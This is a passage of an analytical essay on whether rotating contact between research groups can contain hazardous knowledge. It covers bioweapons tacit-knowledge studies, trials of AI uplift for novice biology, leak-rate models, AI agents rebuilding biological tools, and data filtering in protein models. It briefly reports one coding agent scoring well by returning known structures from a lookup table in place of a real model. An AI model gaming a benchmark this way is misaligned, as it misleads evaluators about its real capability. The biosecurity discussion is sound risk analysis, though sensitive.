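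Much of her evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. One Soviet facility opened in the 1970s with leading virologists on its staff, and they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced people at another site. American scientists, whose programme had started with nobody to learn from, told her that they had needed about two decades. The two programmes differed in too many ways for the gap to measure the value of a teacher, but it is consistent with teaching making learning faster. Her 2014 book adds that Soviet authorities avoided direct links between parts of their programme, and that production staff ran into serious trouble when they tried to scale up what the researchers had developed. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan,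 likewise attributes the capability to the staff's accumulated experience, which money, recipes and equipment could not supply.

Compartments slowed the Soviet programme but did not stop it. In a scholarly discussion of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, note that the Soviet Union went on to produce hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. They list secrecy among the programme's handicaps, along with rigid central planning, shortages and political interference. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the compartments alone.

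The case of Aum Shinrikyo is less clear. This Japanese cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and killed people with the nerve agent sarin, but its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on a study that interviewed leading members. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had no practical feel for bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). So written instructions pass on the ability to make some weapons more readily than others.

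The need for secrecy hindered Aum. After police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. But Bleek blames bungling at least as much as any inherent difficulty, and thinks that if the cult had cleared one obstacle, another would have stopped it. Because several problems could each have stopped the cult, its failure is poor evidence about compartments in particular. It better supports the claim that money and textbooks do not replace practice, though Bleek warns that a future group may be less inept.

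Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews also showed that some of the skill in these programmes belonged to teams, and no member could have taken it elsewhere alone. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid weapons scientists to stay at their old facilities so that they would not sell their expertise abroad. She came to think that this had backfired at some sites, because it kept whole teams in practice. Pairing also keeps teams whole and lets two of them work together, which makes it a sensible way to pass on a team's shared skills, whether they are safety skills or dangerous ones.

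Research on laboratories reportedly found that people need several months to a year of working side by side to pick up skills that can't be put into words. The rounds in the simulation by Cencetti and colleagues lasted five to twenty days. If rounds lasted six months instead, a full rotation through ten groups would take four and a half years.

### Can AI turn skill into a file?

Skills do not stay tacit forever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early years, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then built much of that skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to run it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such devices create new problems that only a skilled person can recognise and fix. An AI model could go further than a PCR machine, since it can answer questions about almost any technique and is itself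 a file that people can copy. If it can teach or use a dangerous skill, copying the file can replace what used to take months with an expert.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given no protocols and were trained only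 in safety and, before the random assignment, in using AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

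The results for individual tasks are somewhat more favourable to AI. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks that followed basic pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. They afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gives a modest benefit, but it may give none.

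The results don't quite fit the idea of tacit knowledge. AI helped most with cell culture, a hands-on craft for which participants could get step-by-step instructions. It helped least with a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents, which is explicit knowledge, because the models often got them wrong. However, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos can be shared as files, and they show some of what Collins's physicists had to travel to see.

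The interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a novice who shows an AI a dish of cells and asks whether they look healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgement. Hong and colleagues also have some evidence on this. Sixty per cent of their AI group uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This supports her only weakly, because people whose cells were dying had more reason to upload images.

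The results from the group without AI may be a bigger problem for premise 1. More than half of these novices learned cell culture in eight weeks from web pages, videos and their own failures, with no teacher, and five completed the whole core sequence. Collins found nobody who had managed this with a TEA laser, but the laser was new and its makers barely understood it, whereas the biology in the trial is mature and suppliers sell standard materials for it. For an established technique, a determined learner may need time and a laboratory more than contact with someone who already knows it, and a schedule of meetings between research groups doesn't control access to either.

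Skills used at a computer are already much easier to copy. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading AI models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with the models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when a novice directed them. In those cases, a person with the model can get the work done without learning the skill.

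The laboratory trial used models from the middle of 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so its modest estimate is a poor guide to how much AI can help a novice at the end of 2026. Specialists expect the barrier to fall. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) say in *Deterrence by Resilience* that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are opening up capabilities that only states once had. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a survey of more than 100 national security experts. In it, 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will raise it within two to three years. The experts worried most about AI helping less skilled actors. Although these are judgements rather than measurements, a laboratory that counts on a technique being hard to learn should recheck that assumption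 every few months.

### Matching the hazard to the lesson

Concentrating meetings in one outside group makes a researcher less likely to receive a dangerous file but more likely to learn a dangerous skill. Suppose a researcher has nine meetings with outsiders in one round, there are nine outside groups, and everybody in one of those groups holds something dangerous. If the researcher meets one person from each group, exactly one of them is a holder. That one meeting is enough to receive a file, but not to learn a technique that takes five sessions. If all nine meetings are with a single group, there is a one in nine chance that it is the dangerous one, in which case nine meetings are enough for either. Concentrating the meetings therefore cuts the chance of receiving the file in that round from certainty to 11% and raises the chance of learning the technique from zero to 11%.

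The same arithmetic applies to safety lessons, which gives four combinations.

| | The safety lesson is short | The safety lesson takes repeated teaching |
|---|---|---|
| One contact passes on the hazard | *Hazard:* a flaw in a widely used program. *Lesson:* install the patch. A bulletin works better than pairing. | *Hazard:* a list of poisons that safety checks miss. *Lesson:* how to design and test better checks. Pairing fits. |
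| The hazard takes repeated teaching | *Hazard:* a bench technique for making a virus more dangerous. *Lesson:* a warning to suppliers to check who is ordering. A bulletin works better, and long pairings help the hazard. | *Hazard:* skill in growing a dangerous virus. *Lesson:* how to make and test a vaccine against it. Pairing spreads both. |

Only the poison list matches the conditions that Cencetti and colleagues simulated. With the software flaw, users are exposed until they install the patch, so delaying the warning would do more harm than delaying the hazard would prevent. The bench technique is the worst candidate, because a round long enough to be worth arranging would teach people the technique, while the warning to suppliers is short enough to email to everyone on the first day.

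The vaccine case is also difficult because many of the skills needed to test a vaccine are the same ones needed to misuse the virus. Someone who learns to grow a virus safely for a vaccine test now knows how to grow it for any purpose. Changing the round length can't prevent this, because people learn the safe and dangerous skills together, so the decision comes down to whom to teach.

Few results fit wholly into one cell of the table. The discovery that an AI model can design poisons includes a piece of news, some files and perhaps a knack for getting good designs out of the model, and each of these spreads differently. A laboratory would therefore have to classify each part separately. It could also try to move its safety lesson to the left-hand column. A team that packages its method as a program others can run, much as manufacturers packaged PCR, no longer needs to spend months with each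 partner, at least for the routine part of the work. It is uncertain whether safety research can be packaged this way. The studies of tacit knowledge cover lasers, weapons and biology, and judging whether a test can be trusted may be as hard to write down as judging a bomb design.

When a laboratory is unsure whether a hazard is a file or a skill, the mistake it cannot undo is treating a skill as a file, because the long pairings it then arranges teach the skill to its partners. If it instead treats a file as a skill, keeping the groups apart and relying on bulletins, its partners learn the harder safety lessons late but can catch up afterwards.

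## What changes when the hazard never dies out?

Premise 3 requires that a hazardous result expire, or that somebody detect it, before the groups change partners. In the simulation by Cencetti and colleagues, infections end after ten days, so when a bubble moves on to its third or fourth partner, many of its members have already recovered. Knowledge in the same simulation never expires, and a hazardous result will spread as that knowledge does unless something makes it harmless.

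### One result and ten groups

Suppose that one of ten bubbles holds a dangerous result. In each round, every bubble meets one it hasn't met before, and any bubble with the result passes it to the whole partner bubble. Two bubbles have the result after one round, and four after two. As many as eight can have it after three rounds, and all ten after four, which is 40 days if each round lasts ten days. Six rounds are always enough for the result to reach every bubble, whatever the order of the pairings. If only the first bubble ever passes the result on, this takes nine rounds, or 90 days, because that bubble has to meet each of the others itself.

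Longer rounds reduced infections in the simulation, but here they only delay the spread. With twenty-day rounds, everybody would still have the result eventually, somewhere between day 80 and day 180. That delay has some value if a team can finish a defence in the meantime. Stronger bubbles don't help much, because a result that passes in one conversation needs only one link to cross between bubbles.

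A more basic problem with the schedule is that enough contact to teach something difficult is more than enough to pass on something easy. Suppose a safety method takes twenty conversations to learn, and the teacher also knows a dangerous result, with a one in ten chance of letting it slip in each conversation. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Keeping it below 5% would require a chance of no more than about one in 400 per conversation. Repeated contact can also spread a disease, but only while the carrier is infectious.

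### No symptoms, and no second chance

Premise 3 also allows for carriers being detected in time. In the simulation, most carriers develop symptoms, and some of them then go into isolation. A researcher who has just heard a dangerous result looks the same as before, and the colleague who mentioned it may not realise that it was dangerous, so nobody knows whose contacts to trace. Even if a manager found out, ten days of isolation would achieve nothing, because the researcher would still know the result afterwards.

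Research can also be posted publicly, which has no equivalent in disease. One upload makes it available to everyone with an internet connection, and after that it no longer matters which bubbles were in contact. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote a proposal for securing dangerous data on pathogens, told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have such data, but that nobody should post it anonymously "where no one can track who downloads it." Trained models raise the same problem. The University of Oxford (2025) notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it openly.

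### How likely is a leak?

If one posting can undo the whole arrangement, the number to watch is the chance that any holder leaks. Suppose that N people hold a result, that each leaks at an average rate of r per year, and that they do so independently. The expected number of leaks in t years is N × r × t, and the probability of at least one is

1 − exp(−N × r × t)

If r is 0.1%, we should expect one leak a year for every thousand people who hold the result. The chance of a leak within a year is then 6.6% if the 68 members of one bubble hold it and 49% if all 680 people do.

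The 0.1% is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such a rate from history, to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need too many people to stay silent. He used three secrets that came out: the mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked back to a yearly rate per person.

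For the NSA he counted 30,000 people over six years, which gives about four leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 per million. Putting his highest and lowest rates into the formula above shows how much the result depends on the rate used.

| Yearly leak rate per holder | 68 holders, one year | 680 holders, one year | 680 holders, ten years |
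|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (assumed) | 6.6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 1.7% | 15% | 81% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

Grimes's own formula uses the probability of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − r)^N, instead of the expected number of leaks per year. The two are nearly equal for small groups, but for 680 holders at the assumed rate his version gives 39% rather than 49%.

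Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is sceptical of Grimes's whole approach. Grimes could only study secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many others have stayed hidden, so his rates may be too high. They may also be too low, because he counted every employee of an institution when far fewer were in a position to know. If only 300 people at the NSA knew enough to expose the programme, the rate for that case would be a hundred times higher, at 0.04%. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the second outweighs the first. Hagen also finds Grimes's three cases too different to support a general rate. Tuskegee was hardly a secret, since the researchers published their findings in medical journals.

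Research secrets also differ from all three in why people reveal them. The people who exposed these scandals were trying to stop wrongdoing, and someone who knows how to make a dangerous tool rarely has that motive. But a researcher may leak through carelessness, for money or out of belief in open science. The students who rebuilt GPT-2, for example, published it to make a point. Hagen observes that confessions often fail to convince the public that a conspiracy took place, but such doubt offers a laboratory little protection, because an attacker who receives a working method can test it.

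Grimes's paper also contained an error that matters for pairing. When he modeled groups that shrink as their members die, the chance that the secret was already out rose and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time as the size of the group changes. His results for groups of constant size were unaffected.

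Pairing needs the corrected version, because the number of holders grows from round to round. In the example with ten bubbles and ten-day rounds, the risk of a leak in the first year at the assumed rate is 47% if the result spreads as fast as possible and 45% if it takes all nine rounds to reach everybody. It would be 49% if everybody had known from the first day. The rotation therefore removes almost none of the risk, since everybody has the result for most of the year. With six-month rounds, the first-year risk would be just under 10%, because only one bubble would hold the result for the first six months and two for the rest of the year.

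### A few recipients matter more than the rest

The formula treats all holders alike, as the epidemic model treats all carriers. But most people who learn a dangerous result will never act on it, and a very few might. If one person in a thousand would misuse it, the chance that a bubble of 68 contains at least one such person is again 6.6%, and the chance for all 680 is 49%. A laboratory therefore learns very little about the risk from knowing that the average recipient is harmless.

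It also matters which part of a publication someone receives, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, different parts help different people. Code is most useful to people who could not have written it, and trained weights are most useful to people who cannot pay for the training. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. A laboratory that knows which of these groups it fears can hold back the corresponding part. A meeting schedule delays every part equally, and delays trustworthy colleagues as much as thieves.

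### Somebody else may find it

Limiting who meets whom cannot contain a result that an outsider works out alone. AI has also made it much easier for attackers to start from a partial description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested what the developers of biological AI tools gain by keeping their code private. AI coding agents received a tool's training data and either the paper describing the tool or only the abstract. Each agent had twelve hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to build its own version, and made three attempts at each level of information. The study then compared the copies with the original on a single measure of performance.

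One of the three tools was a molecule-design program whose developers have never released its code. All four agents matched it, with average scores between 99% and 102% of the original's. For a well-known tool that designs protein sequences, the best agent averaged 101% of the original's score when given only the abstract and 110% when given the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced the third and most complex tool. One scored well on it only by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a model that could generate new ones. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

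These scores somewhat overstate the achievement. The agents had to reproduce only selected functions, could optimise directly for the measure, and may have remembered published code for two of the tools. They also received the training data, which an outsider might struggle to find. But where the data are public, even an abstract may contain most of what a capable agent needs. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) predicts that agents will get better at this. The institute, a British government body, ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

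Software flaws can also be rediscovered. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other AI models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The best model identified the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, covering three of the six flaws, while the other two managed one success between them. By contrast, *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that models can find most real AI-discovered flaws again, though not in any single run, and that spreading the runs across different models finds more because they miss different flaws. The models in that test were given the vulnerable files, so a real attacker, who would have to search a whole project, would face a harder task.

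Rediscovery reduces what secrecy can achieve. Let d be the yearly rate at which outsiders who would publish or misuse the result find it independently. The probability that it gets out within t years becomes

1 − exp(−(N × r + d) × t)

If d is 0.5, or one such discovery every two years on average, the risk over one year at the assumed leak rate is 43% for 68 holders and 69% for 680. Keeping the result in one bubble therefore lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, compared with 43 without rediscovery.

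Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every team relied on it, all of them would publish. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. However, an agreement among researchers cannot stop attackers from making the discovery themselves. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many outsiders might be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but that few could have had its original insights. The coding agents' success is consistent with their view about rebuilding. But the agents worked from descriptions of tools that people had already invented, so their success is weaker evidence of how often outsiders will make a discovery with no hint at all.

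### Models as carriers

AI models are a new kind of carrier because they can retain hazardous material from their training data and make it available to anyone with a copy. Copies don't lose the material over time and can be kept indefinitely. Developers can try to prevent this by filtering the material out of the data before training. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford reported promising results with language models. Models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge after later attempts to train it into them.

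Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a more specialised kind of system in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences, and developers usually release their weights openly. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models in several sizes, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering out this data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, and the effect was greater in larger models. But further training on the omitted data restored nearly all of the lost ability, at a cost a private individual could afford. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

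In the epidemic model's terms, filtering leaves an AI model susceptible rather than immune, since it stays harmless only until someone exposes it to the missing data. The results offer some support for controlling data, because the models learned little about the omitted virus families from other proteins. But Maiwald and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

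If users discover that a model reveals dangerous information, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can retrain it, add a filter or withdraw it. The hosted model then recovers, in the sense that it stops passing the hazard on. The developer of an open model cannot do this to copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies do not recover.

### What people can hold back

A researcher can choose which parts of a finding to share, but an infected person can't pass on only part of a virus. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, recognised that their main finding might be an information hazard, but published it because it shows that developers need other safeguards. They withheld the trained models, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

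This kind of restraint can limit the spread far more than a schedule can. Suppose a bubble with a dangerous result has only a one in ten chance of passing it to its partner during a round. The expected number of bubbles with the result then grows by at most 10% per round, so after nine rounds it is no more than 1.1^9, or about 2.4 bubbles out of ten. With a one in a hundred chance, the limit is about 1.1. Keeping the chance this low for a whole round is hard for 68 people, but easier if only three or four of them know the result.

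Restraint works only if people can tell what is safe to say. The developers of the molecule-design tool kept their code private but described the method in a paper, and the paper was enough for an AI agent to match one of the tool's functions. Knowledge about defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, an AI system that University of Washington researchers built to generate fake news and help detect it. When the team used its detector to screen Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can screen their own fakes in the same way. Safety researchers who spend a round teaching a partner group to build detectors may therefore be handing over part of an attack without mentioning anything they regard as dangerous.

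### Hazards that a fix can end

Some research hazards do die out. Software flaws usually do, because researchers warn the vendor and wait for a fix before they publish, a practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe in 2019 that the delay before publication was often only about a month. Anyone who learns of the flaw after publication can do little harm to users who have installed the fix.

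The length of a round matters again when a fix is coming. If the fix takes 30 days and rounds last ten, the flaw can reach eight bubbles before it becomes harmless, compared with only two if rounds last longer than 30 days. An organisation could therefore satisfy premise 3 for patchable hazards by making each round last longer than it takes to write and install a fix. It would seldom have a reason to, because coordinated disclosure works without any rotation.

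Fixing a flaw may also remove less of the danger than it seems to. *X.js* (2026) examined security advisories for packages of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs on servers. Almost half of the advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in every year up to 2024. Among AI agents and tools, half of the repeat advisories came within 11 days of the previous one. A new advisory may concern different code, and an audit that finds several related flaws at once would produce the same pattern. Still, the figures suggest that patching one flaw often leaves a program open to similar ones, whereas recovery in the epidemic model brings full immunity.

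### Hazards that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe use several older cases to show what happens when no easy fix exists. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand worldwide, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour defend against one. Some discoveries about viruses are similar, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine for certain viruses, such as HIV.

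Shevlane and Dafoe expect many AI hazards to resemble these cases more than software flaws, because AI is often used to exploit the way people deal with each other. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to change. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would be expensive and intrusive, and it would sometimes be wrong. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not weigh this harm against the other benefits of open science.

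Their argument allows exceptions. A large company that controls the platform attackers would use can impose a defence centrally, and it probably has the staff to discover the problem first. A list of poisons that safety checks miss is an intermediate case. Updating the checks would end much of the danger, but only at suppliers that install the update, and the poisons would remain just as toxic.

When no fix for a result is expected, pairing the groups that hold it can only delay its spread to everyone. The laboratory could instead keep the few people who know the result out of the rotation and let their colleagues take part. If five people know it, the chance of a leak is about 0.5% a year at the assumed leak rate. But those five probably understand the danger best, and they would be unable to teach anyone in the other groups.

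## Does pairing separated research groups help them learn?

Keeping researchers apart can contain a hazard, but each group loses most of its contact with people who could teach it something. Pairing groups should make up for some of this loss, and it did in the simulation by Cencetti and colleagues. In that simulation, though, the twenty pieces of knowledge existed from the start and only had to spread, while real research groups also have to discover things. Two laboratory experiments suggest that a period of separation can help with discovery. A field experiment at Harvard and an exchange between two AI companies give some idea of what happens when someone arranges for working researchers to meet.

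### Working apart, then visiting

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students in Montpellier play a computer game in groups of six. Each player tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time, and had 72 attempts of 25 seconds each. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. One of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1, which led to A2 and then A3. Another unlocked B1, which led to B2 and then B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get any further.

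Twelve of the groups were fully connected, so after every attempt each player could see what the other five had tried and how well it had worked. The other twelve groups worked as three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. Then one player from a pair visited another pair for three attempts and returned home for three before the next visit started. Every player made one visit, and every pair received two visitors.

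None of the twelve connected groups found both A3 and B3, though six found A3 and four found B3. Seven of the twelve split groups found both, and all seven then combined them. Twelve groups per arrangement is a small sample, but if the arrangement made no difference, a gap this wide would occur in only about one in 200 experiments (Fisher's exact test).

The connected groups learned from each other too readily. In almost 70% of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so everyone in a connected group was soon on the same path. Few players wanted to switch to the other path, because that meant accepting worse scores for a while. The connected groups led early, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts and then stopped improving. Researchers who need some defence within weeks might still prefer connected groups for their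 early lead.

In three of the five split groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path, so visitors had nothing new to bring. If each pair chose its path by tossing a coin, all three would agree a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. Ten groups choosing this way would all agree only about once in 500 times. But research groups that read the same papers and use the same AI models do not choose independently, so having more groups may not produce more variety.

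In the other two failures, the pairs started on different paths, but the weaker pairs saw a better score during a visit and abandoned their own work. Contact can therefore come too early, before a group has had enough time alone to make its approach worth combining with another's.

The choice of partner also matters. Derex and Boyd describe one group in which two pairs had followed path A and the third had followed path B. The first visit between the two A pairs achieved nothing, while a visit between an A pair and the B pair gave each what it lacked. Rotating partners eventually produces the useful meeting. Someone who knew what each group was working on could arrange that meeting first, but that person could also leak everyone's work.

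*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite. People searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position, and better-connected groups did better even though the map had many peaks of different heights, where a group could easily settle on a poor one. Derex and Boyd think the results differ because a player on the map could jump from any position to any other, so one lucky guess could rescue a group stuck on a low peak. In the remedy game, nobody could reach B3 without first working through B1 and B2.

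This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the two experiments differed in other ways. If it is right, the value of separation depends on the kind of work. Finding the best settings for an existing detector is like searching the map, because anyone can try any setting at any time. Researchers doing that work should probably stay in touch. Developing a new family of safety tests, in which each method builds on the last, is more like the remedy game.

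### Breaks in contact

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports an experiment in which groups in constant contact were also the worst at finding the best answer. Participants worked in trios on the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Each map had 25 cities, and each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve a route. People saw the others' latest routes in every round in some trios, only in every third round from the fourth onwards in others, and never in the rest.

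The experiment also had a second version, in which people could reload their own best route so far with a single click.

| Contact within the trio | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per trio | Shortest route found when people could reload their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

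After Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for map difficulty, practice and pretest scores, the difference between occasional contact (48.3%) and constant contact (33.3%) was statistically significant, but the difference between occasional contact and working alone (44.1%) was not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that constant contact can make it harder to find the best answer, but it does not show that occasional contact is better than working alone.

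Trios with intermittent contact did find significantly better routes on average than people working alone, and their average was as good as that of trios in constant contact. This strengthens the case for contact between safety researchers if every laboratory has to judge its own models competently. If one excellent detector can serve everyone, the average matters less, and separate groups could work alone and publish the best detector.

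The largest improvements came in rounds when people saw each other's routes after working alone. Even the person with the best route in the trio improved in those rounds, despite having no better route to copy. A worse route could still contain a few correct stretches that the leader had missed, and there were more of these after two rounds alone. A strong laboratory might also learn from a weaker partner if the partner had been working on its own ideas.

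Letting people reload their best route removed the advantage of intermittent contact. Bernstein and colleagues explain this by looking at rounds in which someone already had 22 or 23 of the 25 stretches correct. In the trios with intermittent contact, reloading raised the share of such rounds from 10.6% to 17.8%. But people who were this close then improved their route only 2.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% without reloading. They tended to stay with a good answer instead of trying something different and perhaps finding the best route. People therefore saw fewer new routes during the rounds of contact and gained less from them.

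This makes the result hard to apply to research, because researchers keep almost everything and build on saved code, published papers and trained models. The version with reloading therefore looks closer to their work, and in that version the amount of contact hardly mattered. But the players earned 50 cents for each round in which they found the shortest route and nothing for originality, whereas scientists have reasons to try something new. It is hard to know which difference matters more.

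### Ninety minutes at Harvard

Puzzles leave out much of what makes scientists work together. In early 2012, a group at Harvard Medical School built an experiment into a competition for up to $800,000 in medical imaging grants. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes how 402 participants each attended one of three evening events, where they were randomly assigned to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes they took turns standing beside posters of their ideas and walking around to read other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information but had met different colleagues.

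Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, a 75% increase. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for this increase, but even that wide interval may be too narrow. Their basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level, which is inconsistent with a 95% interval that excludes zero. A rough recalculation from their rounded standard error gives a range of about −11% to 161%.

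The estimate is so uncertain because the whole effect is about eight extra pairs. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, whereas about eleven would have done so at the rate for pairs from different rooms.

Sharing a room mostly benefited people who already had a lot in common. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. For people in different areas, sharing a room made no detectable difference. Having published together before predicted a joint application much more strongly than anything the organisers arranged.

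Successful pairing also makes research harder to contain, because the more collaborations it starts, the more contact continues outside the schedule. Two scientists who meet during a round and then write a grant application together will keep talking after the round has ended.

Researchers can also apply for funding together without learning from each other. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same experiment for six more years. Participants had worn badges that recorded when two people stood face to face, and 306 scientists had usable records. To measure learning, Lane and colleagues tracked the subject keywords that cataloguers attach to medical papers. They counted a keyword as transferred if it appeared on one pair member's papers before the event and on the other's only afterwards.

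On average, sharing a room had no significant effect on the transfer of keywords, on joint papers or on how often the two scientists cited each other. This is at most weak evidence against pairing. If difficult knowledge takes repeated contact to learn, scientists should pick up very little of it in a single evening of posters.

Scientists who had between three and eleven keywords in common before the event did seem to benefit from talking. A conversation raised the estimated share of transferred keywords from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six new keywords each. People with less in common gained little, perhaps because they struggled to follow each other, and people with more in common had less left to learn. Lane and colleagues had hypothesised this pattern, but they also tested several outcomes in several kinds of pair, so one or two significant results could be luck.

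Their best-known estimate is that a conversation between scientists in partly overlapping fields led to 1.2 more joint papers. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 and only 1.9% of the pairs had partly overlapping fields.

Scientists in the same field cited each other less after talking. The estimated fall is about three citations per pair, from 0.9. A fall that large is impossible, since citations can't be negative, but the direction may be right. Lane and colleagues attribute the fall to competition, since citing a close rival draws attention to the rival's work. Groups whose work is most alike can follow each other's methods most easily, but may be the least willing to help each other.

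### When Anthropic and OpenAI swapped tests

The nearest case in AI involved two direct competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published their findings together that August. According to OpenAI (2025), it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT.

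Each company gave the other access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, so neither had to hand over model weights or training data. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because these would have interfered with the tests. The exchange covered only models already on the market. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI left out GPT-5, which it had not yet released.

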